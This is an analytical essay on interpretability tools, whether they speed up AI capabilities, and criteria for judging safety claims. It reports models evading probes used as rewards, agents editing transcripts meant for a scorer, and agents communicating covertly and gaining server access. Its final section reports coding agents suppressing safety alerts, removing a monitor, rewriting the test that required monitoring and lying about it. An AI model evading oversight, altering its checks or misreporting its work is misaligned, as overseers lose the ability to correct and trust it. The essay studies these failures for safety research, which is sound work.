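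Research by Google DeepMind staff and a collaborator outside Goodfire gives more reason for caution. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used probes only to penalise a small model's reward, without training through them. The model first exploited mistakes that the probe already made. Later its activations shifted, which made the probe less accurate. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model should prevent this loss of accuracy, but the model could still exploit the probe's existing mistakes. Monitors with random mistakes worked better than real ones of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes leave no pattern for the model to learn. Better-designed monitors reduced the cheating, in some cases to its level before training.

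### What the results say about larger models

Booth reports that the models in Goodfire's November work were about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes more accurate and leave fewer mistakes for a model to exploit. But McGrath writes that large networks pick up everything a dataset entails, whether developers want it or not, and this would presumably include ways around a penalty.

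The experiments can't settle this. Each version of the peeking experiment had only three runs, so even if none failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. Most of the harmful-answer results come from one run per setting. Training length also matters, because some forms of evasion develop more slowly than others. Fel and colleagues say that longer training can damage the original probe even when the scorer is frozen, and that frontier-scale runs remain an open question.

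More capable models may also evade a probe deliberately. Nothing in these experiments suggests that Gemma or Qwen knew about the probes. In July, by contrast, OpenAI's agents researched how to edit the transcripts they expected a scorer to read. Fel and colleagues mention that a model might delete a representation and relearn it later, or interfere with the tools and the people who use them.

Goodfire's founders told The Cognitive Revolution in February that their techniques were immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. That still seems right. The results refute the strongest version of the objection, that training on an interpretability signal must quickly destroy it. They don't show that a developer could tell if training had destroyed a signal for deception, because in every successful experiment the researchers had another way to check the behaviour.

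### Training with some tools and testing with others

McGrath accepts that training on interpretability could spoil Amodei's test. He suggests one solution is to use one set of tools in training and reserve another for testing. Tools used in training run constantly, so they must take little compute, and he would use SAEs and similar methods. A developer needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once before release, so it could use more compute for this, running activation oracles and AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model.

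He acknowledges that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so they may all miss a representation that breaks it. He is more optimistic about tools such as activation oracles because they can detect more complicated patterns.

Even a small weakness shared by the training tool and the test tool could make the test much less reliable. Suppose each tool catches 900 of 1,000 deceptive models. Neither can detect 50 of the models, and each misses another 50 at random. If the developer fixes every model that the training tool catches, 100 deceptive models remain. The test tool will miss the 50 that neither tool can detect and catch about 47 of the others, so its detection rate falls from 90% to about 47%. The rate would fall further if training also pushed models towards forms of deception that neither tool can detect.

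Goodfire's later results partly support the split. More complex probes could read what simple ones missed, and Fel and colleagues found a type of probe that worked for each re-encoding of a concept they observed. But they say there may be other ways to re-encode one. They also knew which concept to look for, while a final test has to find aims that nobody has thought of. In AuditBench, activation oracles and SAEs helped in only one of four conditions, even though nobody had trained the models against these tools.

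Nanda questions how much would be lost by training on interpretability signals, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector and considers Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports experimental. He also points out that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow stand-ins based on a model's outputs but forbid those based on its internals.

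A commenter on his post replied that there is a reason, because developers who train on a model's activations may have no other evidence to fall back on. If training on behaviour teaches a model to hide something, developers can still read its reasoning, and if the reasoning becomes unreliable, they can still examine its activations. The commenter also expected companies to adopt any technique that seemed to solve reward hacking unless someone had already shown that it damaged the check.

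Nanda answered that interpretability includes many techniques, and one kind of tool may work after another has failed. Researchers could test this by planting a hidden aim in a model, training the model against one set of tools until those tools find nothing, and asking a team that doesn't know the aim to look for it with another set. They could repeat the test with larger models and longer training. Until the team succeeds reliably, a developer that trains on interpretability signals has little basis for treating a clean result from the tools it didn't train against as independent evidence. McGrath's own condition for using the technique in a frontier training run is similar.

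### Byrnes's conditional defence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks the objection is entirely right about the usual setup but not about every possible AI. He gives the example of human compassion, since a person can feel bad on learning that a friend is suffering, even without seeing or hearing the friend. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs within the person's learned model of the world, and so acts as a kind of interpretability tool that is part of training.

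People who feel bad when a friend suffers don't usually escape the feeling by losing the ability to understand that the friend is suffering. Byrnes attributes this to the brain storing beliefs and desires in different places and updating them differently. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, and desires change in response to reward. Reward doesn't directly alter the beliefs that trigger it, so it can't directly make them unreadable. Language models lack this separation, and a penalty can change any of their parameters.

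Byrnes doesn't think the separation would make such training safe. He notes that people can avoid thinking about suffering, and that their social instincts fail in many ordinary situations. He later added a more serious case, in which an AI happens to try a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the detector, the plan succeeds, and the reward teaches the AI to use it again. He considers the approach worth studying but accepts that it may not work at all.

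A frozen copy achieves something like Byrnes's separation, because the reward can't change what the probe reads. But the copy also stops learning, whereas a person's beliefs continue to update. As the trained model acquires new abilities, the copy may no longer be able to represent what the model is doing. Byrnes's readers suggested instead using penalties from a probe to update only the parameters responsible for a model's desires. It isn't clear that language models have such parameters, or that a developer could create them without making the model less capable.

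## Whether interpretability research speeds up AI development

Goodfire's probes helped Gemma state fewer falsehoods, which certainly makes it a better product and may make it safer. Some critics fear that interpretability will help companies build more capable AI faster than it helps anyone make AI safe.

People who understand a machine are usually better at improving it. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball compares interpretability to thermodynamics, which scientists developed after engineers had built working steam engines. He hopes interpretability will one day help make AI "more performant" as well as more reliable and aligned.

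The concern is stronger given who will use the findings. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, argues that anyone can use an interpretability advance for safety or capabilities, but that more people work on capabilities and their task is easier. Even a finding equally useful for both might therefore do more for capabilities. Another critic says that understanding gives people slack, which capabilities researchers use up by building a larger, more complicated network that nobody understands. A company that makes money by improving customers' models also has a reason to look for capabilities uses, whatever its researchers originally wanted.

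### The 2023 debate on publishing

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, considered several ways the research could speed up AI development. A discovery might directly improve a model or give another researcher the idea for a better one. Interpretability tools could also shorten experiments, for instance by showing whether a model had learned a concept. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no network that had become more capable because somebody made it more interpretable, but they knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that interpretability work had motivated their research.

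They didn't find this record very reassuring. They thought interpretability would probably become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for alignment, and that it might have done little so far because its tools lagged behind the best models. They also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so five harmless publications would be weak evidence that a major one would be harmless.

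They recommended publishing most work widely but first showing anything that could greatly advance AI capabilities to a small, trusted group. They considered detection methods, such as probes, less risky than basic insights that could change how people design or train networks.

The researchers consulted disagreed about whether interpretability research speeds up AI development. Stephen Casper pointed out that making networks more interpretable usually made them less capable. Another contributor thought that reliably detecting deception would require understanding language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that such understanding would probably lead to massive capability gains. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a large community that shared its findings only among its members and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

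Nanda thought newcomers worried far too much about this. He cared more about which research people chose to do than about whether they published it, and said he would be sad if making models better became the field's highest-status work. In the comments, a critic called Anthropic's early work on transformer circuits great but thought publishing it had probably been quite harmful. Nanda replied that such work could attract many researchers to useful safety problems, and the critic answered that it attracted capabilities researchers too.

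### What H3 took from interpretability

The standard example is H3, a network design that *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) proposed as a less computationally demanding alternative to the usual Transformer. A Transformer's attention mechanism compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention needs. State space models, which H3 builds on, carry forward a summary of fixed size, and their computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. In 2022, however, they were worse than Transformers at language.

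To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two small tests related to induction heads, the pair of attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Anthropic researchers had argued that continuing patterns this way accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. In one test, a special symbol appears twice, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In the other, called associative recall, the model reads a sequence such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to answer "2".

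| Two-layer model | Induction-head test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces, another earlier model | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier models had trouble remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across a text. They designed H3 to do both. In its simplest form, the layer computes

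*Q* × hold(shift(*K*) × *V*)

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* are numbers the layer computes from each token. "Shift" keeps the last few tokens available, and "hold" can store a value for the rest of the text.

In the example, one part of the layer deals with "a". When the layer reads "2", the shift component still holds the "a" before it, so the first multiplication lets "2" through to be stored. When the layer reads "4", the token before it is "c", so this part stores nothing. At the final "a", multiplying by *Q* releases the stored "2".

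The design also worked on ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, better than the earlier state space models (24.0 and 24.9) but slightly worse than a Transformer of similar size (20.6). A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the Transformer.

Interpretability was only partly responsible for this. It gave Fu and colleagues a reason to think that the tests measured something important, and a sketch of how attention solves them. But the associative recall test goes back at least to a 2016 paper, before the work on induction heads, and the multiplications came from an existing method called linear attention. A hybrid of Gated State Spaces with two attention layers also beat the Transformer, scoring 19.8. H3 led Gated State Spaces by 3.0 points without attention layers but by only 0.2 with them, so the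 H3 hybrid's win over the Transformer owes little to the layer that interpretability inspired.

### What became of H3

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* predicted that H3 and Hyena, a related design whose authors also thanked interpretability researchers, would probably not bring advanced AI much closer. Chan replied that people had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but he knew of none that had contributed to the best models. He thought H3 should change few minds, since similar papers already existed. He added that because so few advances last, each case is weak evidence about the risk, but a single lasting advance could matter a great deal.

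Dao, who had worked on H3, developed a successor with Gu called Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023). It combined H3's design with another standard Transformer component and made what the network remembers depend on its input. Gu and Dao again used induction heads as one of two test tasks, and Mamba solved that task on sequences of more than a million tokens. They report that it generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size, and that a 3-billion-parameter version matched Transformers twice as large.

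IBM and Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba-type layers with a smaller number of attention layers. Chan's point about lasting advances is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, although the leading closed developers don't publish enough about their designs to show whether they use anything similar. Interpretability also deserves less credit for Mamba than for H3. The other test task came from older research on memory in neural networks, and much of the work went into making the new design run fast on graphics chips.

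The historical evidence also depends on what counts as interpretability. Potts credits the study of attention, including attention sinks (tokens that attract a lot of attention without carrying much meaning) and unusually large activation values, with many fundamental improvements. He admits that much of this work was informal analysis, unlike most interpretability research. He cites this history as evidence that interpretability is useful, but a critic could use it to argue that interpretability speeds up capabilities.

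### Goodfire's claims about learning

Goodfire's proposal for intentional design, which would let developers choose what a model learns from each example, is also meant to make training more efficient. Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a model one number for a long answer. A written comment such as "the method is right, but you divided by the wrong total in the last step" contains far more information, most of which is lost when it is reduced to a score. Intentional design could use such comments, so McGrath expects models to need fewer examples. He also predicts a "dramatically better return to scale", meaning that extra computing power would improve models more than it does now. Goodfire's essay gives no measurements of either effect.

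McGrath also sees intentional design as a good way to measure progress in interpretability, because researchers can check whether their tools made training produce the desired result. This would give the field the clear feedback it often lacks. But it would also reward researchers for making models better, and Nanda hoped to avoid a culture that does this. Nanda still thought it was important to practise using interpretability in training, even though this could easily improve capabilities along with alignment.

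Goodfire's *Our Series B* says the company is beginning to put more effort into training. Its main product for this is Silico, which lets customers inspect and debug models, including during training, using an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* says that Silico will help models "generalize from less data" and that the internals that make a model interpretable also make it more capable. It gives no figures for these claims.

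Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, described some results in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*:

- Goodfire removed half the parameters from some robotics and biology models without any loss of performance.
- A user repaired a model whose reinforcement learning had gone wrong, so that it began every answer with the same token. Editing the weights restored variety without repeating the training.
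- Goodfire made a language model forget German but not Dutch.
- By checking which concepts were active as a model read its training data, researchers predicted what the data would teach it and found the examples responsible.

The compression result is the clearest capability gain, since a smaller model costs less to run. But engineers have long removed large shares of networks' parameters without interpreting them, so the result should be compared with ordinary compression methods. The repair saved a training run, which could save a large developer a lot of money. The method for predicting what a model will learn from its data is mainly useful for preventing it from learning unwanted behaviour. Removing the examples the method identified worked about as well as changing the rewards, and did about as much damage to other behaviour.

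Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that one method cost about 90 times less per intervention than using a language model as a judge, which matches the saving in the earlier experiment on false statements. It also reports that in another project, feedback from a model's internals led it to propose about 30% more viable candidate materials with the desired properties. This is a capability gain, but in a specialised scientific model that can't cause a catastrophe by escaping human control.

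Interpretability tools no longer lag as far behind the models as they did in 2023, when Anthropic developed its methods on a network with 512 neurons. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Each group of eight graphics chips processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten groups could finish in about six hours. Hobbhahn and Chan's most comforting explanation for the lack of capability gains was that the tools were too far behind, and this is becoming less true.

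### Bigger models and AI agents

Developers can also improve models by making them larger, and the H3 results allow a rough comparison between changing a model's design and increasing its size. On a large collection of text called the Pile, a Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 6.2. An H3 hybrid of the same size had 6.0, while a Transformer with 2.7 billion parameters had 5.7. Doubling the model's size reduced perplexity more than twice as much as changing its design.

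Suppose the computing power that leading developers use for training grows about fourfold each year. A method that halves the computing power needed would then have the same effect as about six months of growth. Mamba might have had that effect if its advantage had held in the largest models, although only part of the gain would be due to interpretability.

The 90-fold saving applies only to scoring answers. If scoring makes up 10% of the cost of a training run, the whole run becomes about 10% cheaper, which is worth less than a month of growth. Probes could matter more if they made it affordable to train on tasks that are now too expensive to score.

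Silico's effect is harder to estimate because it combines interpretability with AI agents, which run on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Balsam says Silico lets researchers do in days what used to take months. A user can run roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week for $1,000 a month. Balsam calls it a fairly general tool for machine learning research. Prime Intellect, which trains AI models, uses it to automate the later stages of training.

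Silico could therefore speed up capabilities research even if examining models' internals contributed nothing. If agents make capabilities research 20% faster, work that would have taken 24 months takes 20. But most of that speed-up would probably happen without Goodfire, because the companies that supply Silico's models can give the same models to their own researchers.

Balsam says Goodfire is "not secretly doing RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This fits with McGrath's commitment, but Goodfire's customers haven't made the same promise. Balsam describes restrictions on cyberattack research and on removing safeguards from very large models. These wouldn't stop a customer from using Silico to build a more capable model.

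### A simple timing model

Suppose the safety work needed for some very capable AI system will be ready 24 months after the system itself. If a new finding saves safety researchers *s* months and capabilities researchers *c* months, then

new gap = 24 − *s* + *c*

If safety methods would be ready 24 months after the AI systems that need them, a finding that saves safety researchers 12 months and capabilities researchers 3 cuts that gap to 15 months. If the finding instead saves safety researchers 3 months and capabilities researchers 12, the gap grows to 33 months. A finding can therefore speed up safety research and still leave people less prepared.

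To add secrecy to the model, suppose keeping a finding within a small group stops it from advancing capabilities at all but also loses two-thirds of its safety benefit, because fewer people can use and check it.

| Finding | Months saved for safety | Months saved for capabilities | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly helps safety, published | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Mostly helps safety, kept private | 4 | 0 | 20 |
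| Mostly helps capabilities, published | 3 | 12 | 33 |
| Mostly helps capabilities, kept private | 1 | 0 | 23 |

It is better to publish the first finding and keep the second secret. But researchers have to decide whether to publish before they know *s* and *c*, and a few findings may outweigh all the others. If 19 papers each help by shortening the gap by half a month, and a twentieth lengthens it by 12 months, the gap still grows by 2.5 months.

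The model treats every month as equally valuable. If any gap at all leads to disaster, a gap of 15 months is no better than one of 33 unless other work closes the rest. The model also assumes the months saved add up, but two findings that remove the same obstacle don't save twice as much time as one, and a finding that somebody else would have published three months later can't save capabilities researchers much more than three months.

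It also leaves out who gets the gain. A careful company with a longer lead might spend the extra time on safety, but if every developer shares the gain, they could all keep racing as before. More capable models may also help with safety research, which would make *s* larger. Some safety work has no end date, since people may have to keep adapting it to each new model.

The critics' argument depends on the ratio of *s* to *c*, and they expect *c* to be larger because capabilities research is easier and has more people. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* countered that capabilities may be easier because there are many ways to improve them, in which case one more adds little. If there are very few ways to solve alignment, a single workable one could be hugely valuable. The commenter didn't claim to know which effect was larger. The examples from H3 to Silico don't settle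 it either, because they show only that *c* is above zero and probably small so far, and *s* is at least as hard to measure.

### Reliability and secrecy

Some gains in capability are also gains in safety. Balsam gives an example in which models had to say who should drive home when one person has had four drinks and everyone else has had eight. They consistently chose the person who had had four. A Goodfire researcher traced the answer to a neuron that responded to the number of drinks, but not strongly enough. Strengthening the neuron fixed the answer without affecting anything else.

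A model that gives better advice about drinking is both safer and more useful, but anyone can spot bad advice of this kind by reading the answer. Fixing many such faults could make companies willing to use AI for more important work and bring in money for larger models, without making those models any less likely to have hidden aims. Improving reliability therefore helps prevent a catastrophe only when it covers the failures that could cause one, such as an agent ignoring its limits.

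Hobbhahn and Chan make a broader version of this reply, arguing that capability gains from understanding might be better than gains from scale and trial and error, because people would at least know more about the systems they built. But they also note that other developers would soon modify the new designs by trial and error and make them harder to understand again.

One way to improve the ratio is to choose narrower projects. The commenter who considered the field harmful overall recommended studying models' values, since the results would be less useful for anything else. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have recently moved towards specific safety problems, which is partly a step in this direction. Another commenter objected that narrow projects solve only known problems, while broader research can reveal unknown ones.

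If researchers kept interpretability results private, most safety researchers couldn't build on them or find mistakes in them, and people outside the few large teams would have trouble entering the field. Nanda considers these barriers toxic to a young academic field and thinks they matter more than some help to capabilities. One respondent in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* accepts that researchers should hold back a finding if they strongly suspect it advances capabilities, but sees no reason to be especially cautious about interpretability as a whole. That seems sensible for probes and audits, although the promised gains from intentional design are a specific reason for caution about training methods.

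Keeping interpretability research secret would also offer less protection than it might have in 2023. Several of the largest interpretability teams work at frontier developers, and Goodfire's researchers now work inside OpenAI. If these teams stopped publishing, outside safety researchers would lose access to their findings, but the companies best able to use those findings to build more capable models would already have them. Balsam says Goodfire has published nearly all its research. If it kept its best training methods as trade secrets, any developer willing to pay could still use them, but few outsiders could check how those methods changed a model.

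## How to tell risk reduction from commercial assurance

A method for controlling what a model learns could keep a dangerous behavior out of one model and make another cheaper to train. Assessing whether interpretability lowers catastrophic risk therefore requires judging each use separately. Six criteria can help, and a project may do well on some and badly on others.

### A named failure and a way to prevent it

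Researchers should name a catastrophic failure and explain how their tool would prevent it, including who acts on the result. For example, a probe could detect an agent copying its own parameters to an outside server, and the network could block the transfer until a person has looked at it. This is a better answer than "making AI more trustworthy", which is too vague, because other people can check each step.

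A team should check every step of its plan, because the plan works only if every step does. If four steps each have a 70% chance of working, independently of each other, the whole plan has only a 24% chance. Testing a probe but not the response to its alarm leaves part of the plan unchecked.

The best evidence for telling risk reduction from commercial assurance is a plan that the researchers wrote before they had results, since a plan is easy to invent afterwards. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it.

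Basic research often has no plan of this kind, so it does poorly on this criterion, but it is better called unclassified than commercial. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected work may lead to the most important discoveries and wants part of the field to continue it. But its own team tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working, then tests any insight on a proxy task.

### A comparison with the cheapest alternative

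If reading a transcript would have given the same answer, the tool hasn't lowered the risk.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this for three tools that read activations: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and SAEs. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, misleading names for two parameters apparently caused the model to make a coding error. The agent could test this by renaming the parameters, running the model 30 times and counting the errors.

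The researchers then gave other agents a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some of these agents could also use one of the tools up to five times, but they predicted no better than the agents without a tool. The tools' output usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other.

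Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these behaviours were simple, and that anyone able to run the model could find the answer by trying the edit. Anthropic often uses the tools on harder cases, where nobody can check the answer. But in its system cards it mostly doesn't compare what the tools found with what a reader could learn from the transcript, so it is usually unclear how much the tools added in those cases.

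A comparison can also be unfair to interpretability, because a tool that adds nothing while a model writes out its reasoning may become valuable if the model stops doing so. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that interpretability researchers have to pay for expensive methods and then compete with methods that don't have those costs. That is a good reason to report cost and accuracy separately, but not to skip the comparison.

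### Unfamiliar cases and concealment

A catastrophe may look unlike anything in an interpretability tool's training data, and a model that causes one may have a reason to hide what it is doing. A company can often find common product faults without testing for either problem.

Auditing methods also become outdated as models improve. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He expected researchers to need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

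A good test would be an auditing game in which the group that prepares the models trains some of them to evade the interpretability tool and doesn't tell the auditors how many are dangerous. The number of dangerous models matters because a tool that caught 20 out of 20 might still miss up to about 14% of similar ones, at the 95% confidence level.

Concealment planted for a test may also be easier to find than concealment that arises naturally. If a developer keeps improving its tool and repeating the test until the tool succeeds, the final score is weak evidence of how well the tool will work on new models. The developer should therefore report every attempt and reserve some models for a final test.

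### Decisions that changed

On 27 June 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity, which staff traced to agents using a software server as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Eleven days later, agents began the activity that led to the break-in. The alert came from an ordinary security tool, but people can ignore a warning from an interpretability probe in the same way.

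Researchers should ask whether a finding has changed a decision to train, release or withdraw a model. Good evidence would be a dated record of what the company planned before and after it learned of the finding.

Behavioural testing appears to meet this standard. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes acted without authorisation. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes the model's behaviour in those tests but doesn't mention its internals. It is unknown whether an interpretability finding has ever stopped a release.

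OpenAI uses interpretability to diagnose faults. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) compares a model before and after a harmful round of training to find the SAE features whose activity changed most. Such a diagnosis would meet this criterion only if it led OpenAI to change its training or hold back a model.

A changed decision can also be misleading evidence of risk reduction. A company might credit a safety finding for a delay it wanted for other reasons, and a falsely reassuring finding can change a decision in a way that increases risk. A good monitor, on the other hand, may not have changed any decisions because nothing has gone wrong yet that would trigger an important alarm.

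### Independence from training and from the seller

Once a developer trains a model against a probe, the probe's score is no longer a separate check on that model. A company that sells the probe also has a financial reason to report that it works. The best evidence therefore comes from a tool the developer did not use in training, tested by people who choose the test cases, can publish failures and are paid the same whatever they find.

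An investigation's formal independence isn't enough if the developer sets its scope. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, says that OpenAI removed no information important to its conclusions, except where noted. But Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings notes that OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 7 to 13 July.

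According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been leaving each other notes since May and had gained administrator access to the software server on 26 June. An investigation limited to that week in July would have missed how this behaviour developed. OpenAI disclosed the earlier events, but outsiders can't always count on a developer to do so.

### The safety gain compared with the capability gain

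The timing model shows why both gains matter. Some tools improve a model directly by finding its faults. Potts cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 developed a method for explaining an image model's decisions and used it to find a classifier that beat the best existing ones.

Researchers could measure one model's safety and capabilities with and without the tool, and report both changes. The ratio alone wouldn't show how large the changes are. A tool that reduces dangerous behaviour by 0.2% and increases capabilities by 0.01% has a ratio of 20 to 1, but hardly makes anyone safer. These measurements would also leave out capability gains that other people make later by building on the work.

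### How Ren and colleagues measured safetywashing

Ren and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how safety and capability are related. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, later co-wrote the AI Frontiers essay against mechanistic interpretability.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of capabilities such as mathematics and general knowledge. They rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread, then weighted the tests so that the models' weighted sums differed as much as possible. Each model's sum is its capability score, and these scores account for about 71% of the variation in the test results.

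They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite rankings.

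| What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers questions about long texts better (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Gives conversational answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| States its confidence more accurately (calibration error) | 0.20 |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
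| Tells users what they want to hear less often (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Knows less that could help make biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with capability. They counted any correlation below 0.40 as low, and the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. They treat the finding as a warning, because a company can raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model and then advertise the result as safety progress. They recommend that safety researchers work on problems that larger models won't solve.

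The results for "alignment" bear directly on commercial assurance. Ren and colleagues mention the argument that alignment has come to mean "business alignment", or satisfying customers' preferences about tasks such as writing code and summarising. They distrust such arguments without measurements, but their MT-Bench result is consistent with this one.

A high correlation means that a property has tended to improve as models became more capable, but the property may still be important. A low correlation can come from a bad benchmark, since even random scores would have a correlation of about zero. A strongly negative correlation doesn't count against the research, because it may mean that the problem is getting worse and needs more work.

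The study also compares models rather than safety methods, which can change the answer. Across language models, the Brier score, which measures how close a model's stated probabilities are to actual outcomes, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. But the score can still be useful for comparing ways to improve calibration in a single model. Interpretability tools are also methods, so researchers should compare results on the same model with and without them.

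Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks, so they give no figure for interpretability. Researchers could adapt the idea by testing a tool on models of increasing size. Suppose a tool catches 30% of hidden faults in a small model and 50% in a large one, while someone reading transcripts catches 25% and 48%. The tool's score rises by 20 points, but its advantage falls from 5 points to 2. Most of the improvement would then come from faults becoming easier to find by any method.

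### What later studies found

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other benchmarks for the same property. Benchmarks presented as measuring the same safety property often ranked models quite differently.

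In one bias benchmark question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Whether a language model graded the answers was also a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than whether they measured the same property. Desai and colleagues caution that safety properties may have several parts, so disagreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that one is faulty.

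*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable correlations can be when there are few models. Two agent-safety measures had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The paper also found that a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 on one benchmark's main measure, higher than five real models. A tool that finds every bad model by flagging nearly all models could mislead auditors in the same way.

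*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safe behaviour. But it measures capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Ren and colleagues had counted those ratings as an alignment benchmark. The result of a safetywashing test therefore depends partly on which benchmarks researchers classify as safety or capability.

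### Four cases compared

Three of the cases are Goodfire's: the filter for personal data at Rakuten, the discovery of signs of Alzheimer's disease, and the use of probes as rewards. The fourth is an investigation that OpenAI announced in October 2026, after two coding agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both cases. In one, a researcher had told an agent not to post messages in Slack, the workplace chat program. The agent first decided that this didn't apply to automatic safety alerts, but then changed its mind and ordered another agent to suppress them. In the other, an agent removed a monitor while moving some code and replaced the test that required monitoring with one that required that there be none. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the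 agent said no.

OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. It plans to run paired tests, restart the agents from the same point to see what they do, and probe their activations.

| Criterion | Personal-data filter | OpenAI's investigation | Alzheimer's biomarkers | Probes as rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a catastrophic failure and a way to prevent it | No | Yes, agents evading oversight; the remedy depends on the cause | No | Partly; it could prevent cheating, but the main result concerns false statements |
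| Beats the cheapest black-box method | No, an ordinary language model did about as well | Unknown | Unknown | Partly; it beat discarding attempts that cheated, in one small experiment |
| Works on unfamiliar cases | Yes, on real messages after training on invented ones | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, from number puzzles to chess puzzles |
| Works when a model conceals | Not tested | Unknown | Not applicable | Unknown |
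| Changed a decision to train, release or withdraw a model | No known case | Unknown | No known case | Unknown for frontier models |
| Independent of training | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No, the probe supplies the reward |
| Independent of the seller or developer | No | No | No | No |
| Safety gain is large compared with capability gain | Little of either | Unknown | Unknown; the gain is scientific | Unknown; fewer false statements improve both |

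The personal-data filter and the biomarkers may be valuable, but it isn't clear how either would prevent a catastrophe. Good results on the other criteria wouldn't change that. It is also uncertain how widely the SAE's advantage as a filter applies. Google DeepMind mentions evidence that SAEs make better classifiers for personal data, but adds that the SAE did worse on English-only data.

OpenAI's investigation has the clearest connection to catastrophe, but the least evidence so far that interpretability will help. The company has already updated its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, without needing to know why the agents acted as they did. Besides probes, it plans to use two methods that don't require reading activations. If those methods explain the behaviour first, the probes may only confirm the answer. If they can't, and the probes suggest an explanation that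 OpenAI then confirms by changing the models' behaviour, this would be some of the best evidence yet for interpretability.

Using probes as rewards has the most experimental support of the four. For now it is a promising way to improve a product, but it will count as risk reduction only once someone shows that it removes a hidden aim the model acts to preserve.

### Why motive and funding are weak criteria

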